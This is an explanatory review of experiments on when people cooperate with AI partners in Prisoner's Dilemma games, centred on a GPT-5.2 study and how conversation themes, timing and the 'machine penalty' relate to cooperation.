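# Which features of an AI's conversation lead people to cooperate with it

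## What is being measured, and what counts as human-like talk?

Researchers who study cooperation between people and artificial intelligence ask when a person will act for a shared benefit with a computer program and when they will look after their own interests. The question has become practical because companies now use large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to write and converse) as negotiators, financial advisers and customer-service agents. People generally cooperate more with such a program when they can talk with it, but it is much less clear which part of the talk is responsible. It could be the timing, the subject matter, the emotional pull, the number of words, or a sense that the two sides understand each other.

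Most of the evidence comes from social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by being selfish, although everyone does better if everyone cooperates. People play them for small sums of real money. The games leave out much of what makes cooperation easy or hard in ordinary life, but they turn cooperation into a choice that experimenters can count.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma, played once and played repeatedly

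The Prisoner's Dilemma is a social dilemma in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had students in Britain play it against OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2, with the following payoffs in points, each worth 8 pence.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 30 for you, 30 for your partner | 0 for you, 37 for your partner |
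| You defect | 37 for you, 0 for your partner | 17 for you, 17 for your partner |

In a one-shot game, which two partners play only once, a player earns more by defecting whatever the partner does. Defecting earns 37 instead of 30 against a partner who cooperates, and 17 instead of 0 against one who defects. If both players defect for this reason, each earns 17, when each would have earned 30 if both had cooperated.

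In a repeated game, where the same two partners play several rounds, cooperating can earn more than defecting because a partner can respond to a defection in later rounds. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, each round had an 80% chance of leading to another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. Suppose your partner will cooperate until you defect, and will then defect for good. If you cooperate throughout, you can expect 5 × 30 = 150 points. If you defect at once, you get 37 points in the first round, 7 more than by cooperating, but only 17 in each of the four further rounds you can expect, for a total of 105.

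This depends on the future being long enough. Write δ for the chance of another round. Cooperation is worth keeping up when

30/(1 − δ) ≥ 37 + 17δ/(1 − δ),

which works out to δ ≥ 0.35. The experiment's 0.8 is well above that.

Repeating the game makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If your partner is going to defect in every round, the best you can do is defect too, so mutual defection remains a stable outcome however long the game lasts. Your best choice therefore depends on what you expect your partner to do. Suppose a player believes the partner is either the unforgiving cooperator just described or someone who always defects, and is choosing between the same two strategies. Unforgiving cooperation earns 150 points against another unforgiving cooperator and 68 against a constant defector. Constant defection earns 105 and 85. The two strategies earn the same on average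 when the chance of facing the cooperator is about 27%, the threshold that Anwar and Georgalos also report for their game. Above that threshold, starting with cooperation earns more on average. A conversation before the first round doesn't change the payoffs, but it can change a player's expectations enough to cross the threshold.

Four rules for playing a repeated game come up again and again in this research:

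- Tit-for-Tat: cooperate in the first round, then copy whatever the partner did in the round before.
- Grim Trigger: cooperate until the partner defects once, then defect for the rest of the game.
- Unconditional cooperation: cooperate in every round, whatever the partner does.
- Unconditional defection: defect in every round, whatever the partner does.

As long as nobody defects, Tit-for-Tat, Grim Trigger and unconditional cooperation all produce the same cooperative behavior. Researchers can tell them apart only in rounds that follow a defection. When Anwar and Georgalos's participants could chat with the AI, only about 16% of rounds were of this kind, so estimates of which rule people were following depend on a small part of the data.

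### Whose cooperation?

Experimenters measure cooperation in two ways. The own cooperation rate is the share of rounds in which the human participant cooperates, and the joint cooperation rate is the share in which both partners do. If two people each cooperate in 80% of rounds, independently of each other, their joint rate is 64%. If a program that never defects replaces one of them, the joint rate rises to 80%, even though the remaining person cooperates no more than before.

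When participants chatted with their partner before every round, Anwar and Georgalos found a joint cooperation rate of 83.2% with an AI partner and 69.0% with another student, a gap of 14.2 percentage points. Participants' own cooperation rates were 84.7% and 76.3%, a gap of 8.4 points that falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The own rate is the better guide to what moves people, because the joint rate also partly measures how the AI behaves.

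### Why a promise that binds nobody might still matter

Economists call this sort of conversation cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, define it as messages that cost nothing, are not binding and cannot be verified, but may still affect what the listener believes. They ask whether a statement of intent is self-signalling, meaning that the speaker would want the listener to believe it only when it is true, and whether it is self-committing, meaning that the listener's belief would give the speaker a reason to carry it out.

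In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, "I will cooperate" is neither evidence that the speaker plans to cooperate nor a reason for the speaker to do so. A player who plans to defect also wants to be believed, because defecting earns 37 points if the partner cooperates and only 17 if the partner defects. An honest player whose partner believes the promise can still earn more by breaking it. The listener has no selfish reason to respond to the promise either, because defecting earns more points even against a cooperator. On this analysis, the promise should not change what either player does.

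Talk is somewhat more credible in a repeated game. "I'll cooperate as long as you do" is self-committing when δ is high enough, because Grim Trigger is a best reply to Grim Trigger. It is still not self-signalling, since a player who plans to cheat also gains if the partner agrees to cooperate. Farrell and Rabin make this argument about two firms that agree to restrict their output, and they are not confident that such talk is harmless just because it is suspect in theory.

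They also point to evidence that people playing a Prisoner's Dilemma for moderate stakes act as though mutual cooperation carried a psychological reward. Each player then wants to cooperate if the other will, which gives them a reason to listen to each other's promises. This explanation is plausible for two humans, but it is far from obvious that people feel the same reward when their partner is a machine.

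### The machine penalty

The machine penalty is the amount by which people cooperate less with a machine than with a human in the same situation. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2024) reviews the evidence and cites a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in which people cooperated with 49% of human partners but only 36% of machines. The participants expected the same level of cooperation from both, so pessimism about machines does not explain the difference, and some people seem willing to exploit a cooperative machine. In a dictator game, where one player decides how to split some money, people gave 39% to a human and 16% to a machine.

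However, people may cooperate less with a machine simply because it plays badly. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, ruled out this explanation by using only human players and deceiving some of them. Nearly 2,000 people played in groups of four, and in some groups the researchers told each person that the other three were machines. In each round, the players put tokens into a common pool, which grew by 60% and was then split equally among the four. In the simplest version, people who thought they were playing with machines put in less, by an estimated 2.4 to 4.0 tokens per round.

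Experiments with talking AI can rarely isolate one difference between an AI partner and a human one. Anwar and Georgalos told participants truthfully that they were dealing with an AI, which also wrote its own messages and made its own choices. When participants paired with the AI behaved differently from those paired with a human, the cause could have been the label, the messages, the choices or some combination.

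### Three meanings of "human-like"

One popular idea for reducing the machine penalty is to make machines more human-like, or anthropomorphic. The word covers at least three things, and a machine can have one without the others.

Human-likeness can refer to an AI's appearance (a face, a body, a voice, a human name), its language, or the listener's belief that there is a mind behind the words. DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*, use "anthropomorphism" in roughly this last sense, to mean attributing human qualities to something that is not human. Designers often use the word for the features they build. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) calls the designers' side "anthropomimesis" to distinguish the two. Xiao and Ng (2025), in *Humanizing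 Machines*, treat both as parts of a two-way process in which designers put in cues and users project a mind onto them.

Language matters most here. DeVrio and colleagues collected 395 examples of chatbot output that people had described as human-like or harmful, and sorted the wording into 19 types. One of the more striking cases came from Microsoft's Bing Chat, which had no face or body: "Please don't hate me. Please don't judge me." *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) tracks 14 behaviours and divides them into self-referential ones, in which a model describes itself in human terms, and relational ones, in which it treats the user as a person would, for example with empathy or validation. Anthropomorphic communication is talk by an AI that has features of human talk, such as first-person speech, expressed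 feeling, promises and small talk. There is no natural zero point for measuring how human-like an AI's talk is because, as DeVrio and colleagues observe, all language is human to begin with.

Belief that an AI has a mind needs to be measured separately from cooperation. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, asked participants in a Prisoner's Dilemma how far their partner seemed capable of experience, meaning the ability to feel, and of agency, meaning the ability to act and take responsibility. Human-like wording seems to encourage such beliefs. Ibrahim and colleagues compared 1,101 people who had talked with either a highly or a minimally human-like AI, and their impressions matched the difference in language. But people who think an AI seems to have a mind may still be unwilling to give up 7 points for it, so evidence of the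 belief does not show that they will cooperate.

### Five features of a conversation

The type of conversation means its timing and format. Partners may not chat, may chat only before the first choice (pre-play talk), or may chat before every round. They may write freely or pick from ready-made sentences.

A message's theme is what it is about. Anwar and Georgalos sort messages into twelve themes, including proposals to cooperate, promises, threats of punishment, talk of forgiveness, reasoning about payoffs, and social or emotional remarks. "Let's both cooperate" counts as a proposal, but "if we both cooperate we each get 30" counts as reasoning about payoffs because it doesn't explicitly recommend cooperating.

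Tone is how a message appeals to the listener. An emotional message appeals to feeling: "I'd be so glad if we could trust each other. Let's both cooperate." A rational one gives reasons and payoffs: "Let's both cooperate, because 30 points each beats 17 each." A strategic one sets out conditions and consequences: "I'll cooperate as long as you do, but if you defect, so will I from then on." All three invented messages are meant to produce the same outcome, but the strategic one also contains a threat, so it differs from the others in theme as well as tone. This is hard to avoid and complicates any comparison between tones.

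Length is the simplest feature to measure, usually by counting words or messages. The hardest is perceived mutual understanding, which is a person's sense that they and their partner each understand what the other means and intends. Researchers have to ask participants about it because a transcript does not record it.

### Going together and causing

Even if people cooperate more after conversations that have one of these features, an AI that uses more of it may not increase cooperation. A result from Anwar and Georgalos shows how such a correlation can mislead. When partners chatted before every round, speakers who had just talked about forgiveness or repair cooperated in their next choice 58.3% of the time, compared with 89.0% after messages without such talk. Read as cause and effect, these figures would suggest that talking about forgiveness makes speakers less cooperative.

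The more likely explanation is that people and AIs talk about forgiveness when something has already gone wrong. In a typical message of this kind, the sender announces a defection now and offers to return to cooperation later. In messages sent before the game starts, when there is nothing yet to forgive, the gap shrinks from 30.7 points to 3.2. Anwar and Georgalos rightly label all these figures as associations, not causal effects.

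Cooperation can also influence how people rate a conversation. In the human pairs that Wang and colleagues studied, people who found their partner's messages clearer also cooperated more. But they gave those ratings after playing, and a pleasant game may have led them to remember the messages as clearer. The same concern applies to any measure of mutual understanding that comes from a questionnaire at the end.

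A randomised test deals with both problems. To find out whether an emotional tone raises cooperation, a researcher could write two sets of AI messages that propose the same plan in about the same number of words, one with expressions of feeling and one without, and randomly assign each participant to one set. The AI would choose its moves by the same fixed rule in both groups, such as Tit-for-Tat, so that only the words differ. The researcher would then compare the participants' own cooperation rates between the two groups, including everyone assigned to each. With enough participants, random assignment spreads trusting and suspicious people evenly across the groups, so a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the wording.

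Varying one conversational feature at a time is hard with a live language model. An instruction to be warm may also lead the model to write more, promise more or defect less, in which case the experiment has randomised several features together. Experimenters also can't randomly assign mutual understanding itself. They can randomise something that ought to increase it, such as having the AI restate the participant's plan, but the restatement might raise cooperation for some other reason.

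Even a planned comparison can lack random assignment. Anwar and Georgalos ran their two AI chat treatments, pre-play talk and a chat before every round, at Lancaster. They ran the sessions without chat at Birmingham because they had used up the Lancaster pool of volunteers. They argue that the two student populations are comparable, which seems reasonable. Still, their comparison of chat with no chat relies on that assumption, unlike their comparison of the two chat treatments.

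## Does talking with an AI make people cooperate more?

Researchers have known since the late 1950s that people cooperate more when they can talk to each other. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) pooled 45 estimates of the effect and found an average of d = 1.01, an increase in cooperation of about one standard deviation. Face-to-face discussion had a larger effect (1.21) than written messages (0.46). People type their messages in the experiments with language models, so 0.46 is the fairer benchmark.

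There is some reason to expect conversation with an AI to raise cooperation even less. *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) found that talking face to face raised cooperation between humans by 56 percentage points, and attributed roughly 74% of this increase to people working out whether their partner was the cooperative type. A language model in a text chat has no face to read, and it can type a friendly promise whatever it is about to do. If conversation helps mainly by letting people judge their partner, chatting with an AI shouldn't help much.

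### What happened with GPT-5.2

Talking with an AI made people cooperate much more in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment. They divided 234 participants into four groups. Three groups played against GPT-5.2: one without talking, one that talked before the game began, and one that talked before every round. The fourth group also talked before every round, but with another student.

Everyone played seven repeated games. The AI started each game with no memory of the earlier ones and did not know how many games there would be, so each game was roughly like meeting a new partner. The researchers drew the game lengths in advance and used the same lengths for everyone, so no group could do better by getting longer games. Participants had to pass a quiz on the rules before they started. One game, picked at random, determined their pay, and they earned £14.89 on average, including a £5 fee for turning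 up.

These are the participants' own cooperation rates:

| Partner and talk | Participants | All rounds | First round of each game | Last three games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no talk | 54 | 48.9% | 57.7% | 54.8% |
| AI, pre-play talk | 72 | 84.1% | 91.5% | 84.0% |
| AI, talk before every round | 54 | 84.7% | 88.9% | 82.9% |
| Human, talk before every round | 54 | 76.3% | 82.8% | 80.0% |

People cooperated about 35 points more with an AI partner when they could talk with it, either before the game or before every round. The AI's moves can't explain much of this increase, because it nearly always started by cooperating, whether or not it could talk. It did so in 98–100% of games without talk, 89–99% with pre-play talk and 96–100% with talk before every round.

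Depending on which of the seven games they were in, 50–65% of participants cooperated in the opening round when they couldn't talk with the AI, and 85–93% did when they could talk before every round. The lowest rate with talk was 20 points above the highest rate without it. In the first game, participants made their opening move before seeing the AI do anything, so the difference there must have come from the talk or from differences between the students.

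The no-talk group played at Birmingham and the AI chat groups at Lancaster, so differences between the students could explain some of the 35-point gap. They probably don't explain much of it, because the human pairs also played at Birmingham and cooperated in 76.3% of rounds when they could talk, so students there were not unusually reluctant to cooperate. Still, the size of the effect is less certain than the paper's small margins of error imply.

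Experience can partly substitute for talk. Without talk, the joint cooperation rate rose from 34.3% in the first three games to 52.2% in the last three. With talk, it stayed close to 80% throughout. By the last three games, the effect of talk on people's own cooperation had shrunk to 28 or 29 points.

This effect is still large compared with the average effect of talk between humans. Joint cooperation was about 1.2 standard deviations higher with either kind of talk, going by the group averages and standard deviations that Anwar and Georgalos report, compared with Balliet's average of 0.46 for written messages. But Balliet's average covers many kinds of social dilemma, and talk seems to have larger effects in repeated two-person games. In an experiment by Andres, cited by Anwar and Georgalos, pre-play chat between humans raised cooperation by 48 or 57 points, depending on how much a player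 lost by cooperating alone. The AI result is therefore in line with the effect of talk between humans in similar games.

### How talk can change the better choice

The player in the earlier example, choosing between Grim Trigger and constant defection, gains 45 points by cooperating if the partner is playing Grim Trigger and loses 17 if the partner always defects. The threshold is therefore 17/(17 + 45), or about 27%.

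Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that your partner is playing Grim Trigger. You would expect to lose 4.6 points by cooperating, so you defect. If a short chat raises your estimate to 90%, you would expect to gain 38.8 points by cooperating, so you cooperate. Someone who started at 40% would have cooperated without the chat. On this account, talk increases cooperation by changing the minds of people whose initial estimate was too low for them to cooperate.

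Talking must do more than make people more likely to expect the AI to cooperate, though. The participants who couldn't talk saw GPT-5.2 open with cooperation in almost every game, and after three or four games they had good reason to expect it. Yet no more than 65% of them opened with cooperation in any of the seven games.

One possible explanation is that some of them expected the AI to cooperate no matter what they did. Against such a partner, always defecting earns 5 × 37 = 185 points on average, while always cooperating earns only 150. Suppose you are sure that the AI will start by cooperating, but you don't know whether it will retaliate with Grim Trigger or keep cooperating. Always defecting then earns 105 points if it retaliates and 185 if it doesn't, so cooperation is better only if you think the chance of retaliation is at least 35/80, or about 44%. A chat could raise your estimate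 above this threshold if the AI announces that it will punish defection, which GPT-5.2 usually did.

Any participants who thought the AI would let them defect unpunished were wrong. Without chat, it punished almost every defection, for an average of 2.4 rounds, and in about 60% of cases it kept punishing until the game ended. Talking with the AI may have spared people from learning this by being punished. Anwar and Georgalos did not ask participants what they expected the AI to do, so we can't tell from their data which belief changed. They suggest measuring these expectations next.

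### One conversation or many

Talking before every round added only 0.6 points to what a single conversation achieved (p = 0.89). This is surprising if you compare it with *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty* (Dvorak and Fehrler, 2024), an experiment with pairs of humans from which Anwar and Georgalos took their payoffs, the number of games and the 80% chance of another round. They reanalysed its data to get these own cooperation rates:

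| | No talk | Pre-play talk | Talk before every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human partner (Dvorak and Fehrler) | 26.1% | 78.8% | 89.7% |
| AI partner (Anwar and Georgalos) | 48.9% | 84.1% | 84.7% |

Between humans, talking before every round added about 11 points. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that ongoing talk helps restore cooperation after a defection, and that this was seldom needed with an AI that almost always opened with cooperation and rarely defected first.

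That is plausible, but the two experiments also differed in how accurately players saw each other's choices. Dvorak and Fehrler were interested in cartels, whose members often can't see clearly what the others are doing, so they built errors into the game. Each choice had a 10% chance of showing up as its opposite, and the partner's payoff was based on the mistaken version. If these errors are independent and both players keep cooperating, the chance that at least one appears to have defected is 19% in any round and 65% over five rounds. So even pairs who intended to cooperate often had an apparent betrayal to talk about. Participants playing against GPT-5.2 saw every choice correctly.

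The errors also make cooperation riskier from the start. On average, a cooperator in Dvorak and Fehrler's game earned 27 points against another cooperator and 3 against a defector, while a defector earned 35 against a cooperator and 19 against another defector. With these numbers in the earlier calculation, Grim Trigger gains 24 points against a like-minded partner and loses 16 against a constant defector, which raises the threshold from 27.4% to 40%. Because of this difference, a comparison down the table's columns does not show that people cooperate more readily with machines than with humans when nobody can talk. Anwar and Georgalos also warn against comparing the levels.

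To separate the two explanations, you would need human pairs who play without errors and talk only before the first round, and Anwar and Georgalos had no such group. There is some evidence that the AI is not what matters, and one good conversation may be most of what people need to cooperate with any partner. In experiments with human partners, Balliet found no significant difference between the effects of talking before and during repeated dilemmas. Dvorak and Fehrler say that pre-play talk is enough for high and stable cooperation when both players get the same information about what happened.

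Although the paper found that more talk with an AI adds nothing, a gain of a few points in cooperation is quite possible. Participants still defected in about 16% of rounds after pre-play talk, so there was room for improvement. Based on the paper's standard errors, the true difference probably lies between 6 points lower and 7 points higher, which makes an 11-point gain unlikely.

### Who defects first, and which rules people follow

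When cooperation with the AI broke down, it was nearly always the human who had defected first.

| | No talk | Pre-play talk | Talk before every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which cooperation broke down | 64.3% | 26.8% | 31.7% |
| Share of these in which the human defected first | 99.6% | 81.5% | 95.0% |

Multiplying the two rows shows that people defected first in about 64% of all games without talk, 22% with pre-play talk and 30% with talk before every round. The main effect of talk was to stop people from taking advantage of a partner that had started out cooperating.

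Talking before every round seemed to make people more forgiving of defections. Punishments became shorter, averaging 0.85 rounds, and people left 67.9% of defections unpunished. This didn't raise cooperation overall, perhaps because cooperation still broke down at least as often. The AI seldom defected first, so there is little evidence of how people respond when it does.

Anwar and Georgalos also estimated which rules people were following. They compared each participant's choices with those of six candidate rules, allowing for occasional slips, and found the mix of rules that made the observed choices most likely. The candidates were the four rules described earlier, a rule that punishes a defection for two rounds, and Win-Stay Lose-Shift, which repeats a choice that went well and changes one that went badly.

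| Estimated share of participants | AI, no talk | AI, pre-play talk | AI, talk before every round | Human, talk before every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional defection | 40.2% | 2.4% | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| Unconditional cooperation | 5.6% | 13.7% | 40.1% | 14.6% |
| Tit-for-Tat | 9.4% | 8.1% | 0.0% | 39.5% |
| Grim Trigger | 40.0% | 55.6% | 12.4% | 28.3% |
| The other two rules | 4.8% | 20.2% | 41.9% | 12.3% |

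The top row is the most reliable. Constant defectors are easy to recognise, and talk all but eliminated them.

The results in the other rows are less certain. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that people reciprocate with a human but cooperate unconditionally with an AI. The drop in Tit-for-Tat is statistically clear (p = 0.001), but the rise in unconditional cooperation is not (p = 0.062), with a plausible range from slightly below zero to 52 points. A bigger problem is that few rounds followed a defection, and the cooperative rules can only be distinguished in those rounds. They made up 28.5% of the data among human pairs and even less with the talking AI. In most of the AI games where cooperation broke down, the person had defected first, which none of the cooperative rules prescribes. Many of the people classified as unconditional cooperators may never have had a reason to retaliate.

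### Is there still a machine penalty?

Anwar and Georgalos found no machine penalty among participants who could talk to their partner. If anything, they cooperated more with the AI than with each other, although the difference fell to 3.0 points in the last three games (p = 0.56).

In the first experiment in *People Are Highly Cooperative with Large Language Models* (Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov, 2025), 100 people played a thirty-round Prisoner's Dilemma against a human, a simple bot and a GPT model that responded in real time. In the second, 192 people played a one-shot game against a human or a language model, and half could communicate with their opponent first. People cooperated with the language models at high rates, but about 10 to 15 percentage points less than with humans. Communication increased cooperation equally with both, so the gap remained.

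Niszczota and colleagues report that communication increased the "likelihood" of cooperating by 88%, which could refer to the probability or to the odds. If 50% of people cooperate without talk, an 88% increase in probability would take them to 94%, while an 88% increase in the odds would take them to about 65%. The odds are the more natural reading. An 88% increase in probability is impossible if more than 53% of people already cooperate, and it would widen the gap between humans and machines. For example, starting rates of 50% and 40% would become 94% and 75%. With odds, they would become 65% and 56%, so the gap would hardly change, which fits what the researchers describe. If this reading is right, talk added about 15 percentage points in the one-shot game, less than half of what Anwar and Georgalos found in repeated games.

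Even 15 points is more than the belief mechanism can explain. In a one-shot game, defecting always earns more, however likely a player thinks the other is to cooperate. Some people must therefore have had another reason to cooperate with a program after talking to it. Anwar and Georgalos point to an older idea from social psychology, that discussion leads people to make commitments which they then feel bound to honour. Perhaps this happens even when the other party is a machine.

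Chance is unlikely to explain why the two studies disagree about the penalty. Anwar and Georgalos's figures are compatible with anything from no difference to about 17 points in the AI's favour, and a penalty of 10 to 15 points is well outside that range.

Part of the answer may be that the study's human pairs were a low baseline. They cooperated in 76.3% of rounds, compared with 89.7% for Dvorak and Fehrler's pairs, who had to cope with random errors and should have found cooperation harder. Shorter chats may be the reason, since people had only 40 seconds to talk with each other before each round but 120 seconds to talk with the AI. The extra time was meant to allow for delays in the AI's replies, so the difference in usable time was smaller than it looks, by an unknown amount. The human pairs also played at a different university from the people who chatted with the AI.

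The choice of human comparison group can reverse the conclusion. In the first version of their paper, published in March 2026, Anwar and Georgalos had no human group of their own and used Dvorak and Fehrler's pairs for comparison. Cooperation with the AI levelled off at around 82% while cooperation between humans became almost complete, so they concluded that people cooperate with an AI without trusting it as they would a human. Once they had recruited their own pairs, cooperation with the AI was no longer lower than cooperation between humans.

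The kind of game probably matters too. In a repeated game against a partner that will retaliate, even someone who cares nothing for the partner has a selfish reason to cooperate. A one-shot game removes that reason, so if people feel less obliged to a machine than to a human, they should cooperate less with the machine in that kind of game. Repetition alone doesn't seem to be enough, since Niszczota and colleagues' first experiment was also repeated. But their participants met humans and machines in the same session, which invites comparison, whereas Anwar and Georgalos's participants met only one kind of partner.

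Other experiments suggest that the machine penalty exists but depends on the circumstances. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) ran a large online experiment in which ChatGPT took over the partner's decision in several two-player games, and people became less cooperative, less trusting and less fair. Even with conversation, only one of the three AI personas in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* drew as much cooperation as a human partner. It is too early to say that talking removes the penalty in general.

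### Preset messages, structured promises and free chat

Long before machines could hold a conversation, they could get people to cooperate more by sending them messages. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) tested an algorithm called S# with people in five repeated games. S# learned how to play each game and sent its human partners ready-made messages. According to Anwar and Georgalos, the messages roughly doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, raising it to the level of human pairs.

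Without its messages, S# often failed to establish cooperation with people. According to a follow-up paper, *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, it did much better without messages when its partner was another machine of the same kind. The algorithm could evidently cooperate without words, but people seem to have needed a way to tell what it was trying to do, and a few stock sentences were enough to provide one.

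*When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (Ng, 2023) used a more structured format, in which players could propose cooperation and commit to it before making their choice. Participants played six rounds with an AI or human partner who was either cooperative or uncooperative. When the partner proposed cooperation in the first round, 80–90% of participants cooperated as well, and more than 75% kept their promise. When the partner kept proposing cooperation and honouring it, about 60–80% of participants did the same throughout, whether the partner was a human or an AI. The experiment had no group without communication, though, so we can't tell how much the proposals added. Cooperative and uncooperative partners also made different choices, and participants may have been responding to those rather than to the proposals.

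Even between humans, a formal promise does not guarantee cooperation. Anwar and Georgalos mention an experiment by Camera, Casari and Bigoni in which strangers could make structured, binding promises, and cooperation did not increase. The players knew only how their group behaved as a whole, which may have made it hard to rely on any one person's promise.

Free chat allows much more than either of these formats. People can ask the AI what it plans to do, object to its proposal or negotiate a different one, but it is unclear whether they cooperate more as a result. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, free chat with GPT-5.2 raised joint cooperation from 45% to a little over 80%, a factor of about 1.8, while S#, a far simpler program, roughly doubled it with stock phrases. This is only a rough comparison because the games and starting rates were different. None of these experiments randomly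 assigned people to preset messages or free chat with the same AI. Still, the results raise the possibility that a clear proposal matters more than a fluent conversation.

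## What do people and AIs say to each other, and does it predict cooperation?

If a few stock sentences can get people to cooperate, transcripts of free conversations might show which kinds of sentence have that effect. Anwar and Georgalos searched their transcripts for twelve themes and compared what each speaker said with what that speaker did next.

### From transcripts to themes

They coded each turn separately, counting everything one speaker wrote in a single chat as one turn, even if it was several messages. A turn can contain several themes or none. For example, "Let's both cooperate, that's 30 each" contains a proposal and payoff reasoning.

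There were 3,604 turns with text. The seven games lasted 30 rounds in total, so the 54 people who could talk with the AI before every round had 1,620 chances to do so, but only 849 of those chats contain text. They apparently passed up nearly half their chances, which may be one reason the extra conversations added so little cooperation.

A short computer program, not a language model, coded the messages by searching for about 1,150 wordings. It had no information about who was speaking, which group they were in or what they chose. It coded "if you cooperate, so will I" as a conditional offer and "if you defect, so will I" as a threat. It counted a bare "ok" as agreement only if the partner had proposed a plan.

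To check the program, Anwar and Georgalos each coded 386 turns by hand and then settled their disagreements. They used half of the conversations to develop the program's rules and the other half to test it. They had initially agreed about promises in 84.3% of the test turns. Settling a disagreement over a yes-or-no question means siding with one coder, so the two coders must have matched the final coding about 92% of the time on average, assuming they didn't change the cases they agreed on. The program matched it 90.9% of the time, so it was about as accurate as the average human coder.

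Some themes are much harder to recognise than others. Cohen's kappa is a better measure of this than raw agreement, because it is 0 if coders agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. The two coders scored 0.863 on threats but only 0.463 on social or emotional remarks. On predictions of the partner's behaviour, they agreed on 98.5% of turns but scored slightly below zero, because the theme was so rare that they could agree on nearly every turn by almost never using it. The coders had also written the codebook themselves, so outsiders might agree less.

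### Who says what

The table shows the percentage of turns that contained each theme. It leaves out predictions and remarks about the task itself.

| Theme | AI, pre-play | People to AI, pre-play | AI, every round | People to AI, every round | People to people, every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment or promise | 97.5 | 39.0 | 99.2 | 27.1 | 45.2 |
| Threat to punish | 95.5 | 10.9 | 64.1 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
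| Conditional offer | 85.8 | 4.7 | 60.1 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Payoff reasoning | 77.8 | 32.4 | 68.3 | 13.8 | 5.5 |
| Agreement to a plan | 66.9 | 38.2 | 61.4 | 18.8 | 17.7 |
| Proposal to cooperate | 52.4 | 45.8 | 54.5 | 35.2 | 19.5 |
| Forgiveness or repair | 19.5 | 4.7 | 18.7 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Trust and reliability | 18.5 | 15.4 | 13.2 | 12.1 | 2.3 |
| Social or emotional | 8.8 | 17.7 | 6.5 | 19.1 | 8.9 |
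| Question about plans | 4.7 | 34.1 | 2.4 | 30.2 | 16.7 |

GPT-5.2 said much the same thing before almost every game. It made a commitment, threatened to punish defection and usually offered to cooperate as long as the participant did. It set out a rule for the rest of the game, most often Tit-for-Tat, in 98.2% of its pre-play turns, while people set out a rule in 20.9% of theirs. People were more likely to ask what the other player was going to do, which the AI rarely asked. They were also about twice as likely as the AI to say something social or emotional, so the AI's warmth probably doesn't explain why these conversations led to cooperation.

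Pairs of people talked differently again. Their 932 turns contained no threats, conditional offers or mentions of forgiveness, and people often just announced what they were about to do. Yet Tit-for-Tat was the most common rule in the estimates for this group. People may follow rules they wouldn't think to state, or the estimates may be wrong.

People had more time for each chat with the AI than with each other, and a longer turn has room for more themes, so these results don't establish that people reason more with a machine. Anwar and Georgalos also suggest that people may have been responding to the AI's long, strategic messages. Their significance tests don't help much here, because both the partner and the timing of the talk differ between the groups. Their regression compares human pairs with people who talked with the AI only before play.

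Percentages of turns can also mislead when one group has more turns than another. People reasoned about payoffs in 0.31 turns per game whether or not they could talk with the AI before every round (about 117 turns in 378 games when they could, and 158 in 504 when they couldn't). Payoff reasoning still fell from 32.4% to 13.8% of their turns when they could talk before every round, because they took more turns overall. Threats did become rarer, falling from roughly one in every ten games to one in 27.

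### Which themes came before cooperation?

The next table compares turns that contained a theme with turns that didn't. Each figure is the difference in how often the speaker then cooperated, in percentage points.

| Theme | With AI, pre-play | With AI, every round | Human pairs, every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment or promise | +2.6 | +7.5 | +6.5 |
| Proposal to cooperate | +0.4 | +2.5 | +7.2 |
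| Threat to punish | +0.5 | +4.9 | none made |
| Conditional offer | 0.0 | −0.2 | none made |
| Payoff reasoning | −1.1 | +2.3 | +9.7 |
| Question about plans | −1.5 | +2.3 | −11.1 |
| Social or emotional | −0.6 | −3.7 | +1.0 |
| Trust and reliability | −6.3 | −13.5 | −19.5 |
| Forgiveness or repair | −3.2 | −30.7 | none made |

Anwar and Georgalos ran significance tests on the first four themes and on whether the speaker stated a rule. None of the five was significant in pre-play talk. Speakers cooperated after 94.4% of pre-play turns and defected after only about 55, so there was little variation to explain. With talk before every round, only commitments were significant (p = 0.026).

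This one positive result is weaker than it looks. The figures for conversations with the AI combine its turns with the participants', and the AI made a commitment in almost every turn. Only about 7 of the 626 turns without a commitment were the AI's. The test therefore mostly compares people's turns without a commitment to turns with one, nearly four in five of which were the AI's. If the AI cooperated somewhat more than people did, commitments would appear to predict cooperation even if they had no effect.

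The paper reports twelve such tests. If none of the themes were actually related to cooperation and the tests were independent, there would be about a 27% chance of at least one result this strong.

The pooling problem doesn't affect the human pairs, where the gap after commitments was almost as large, at 6.5 points. But it was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), and the data are consistent with anything from a modest negative association to a strong positive one. The standard errors may also need checking, because the paper counts 66 speakers in a group of 54 participants.

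A check in the appendix suggests that pooling the groups can affect the results. In the 386 hand-coded turns, which mix all three groups, promises, proposals, conditional offers and stated rules were all associated with significantly more cooperation. When Anwar and Georgalos analysed each group separately, using the program's coding, most of these associations were too weak to distinguish from chance. One likely reason is that the AI stated most of the rules and also cooperated more than the human pairs did. The hand-coded sample also included some conversations chosen for being difficult, which could explain part of the difference.

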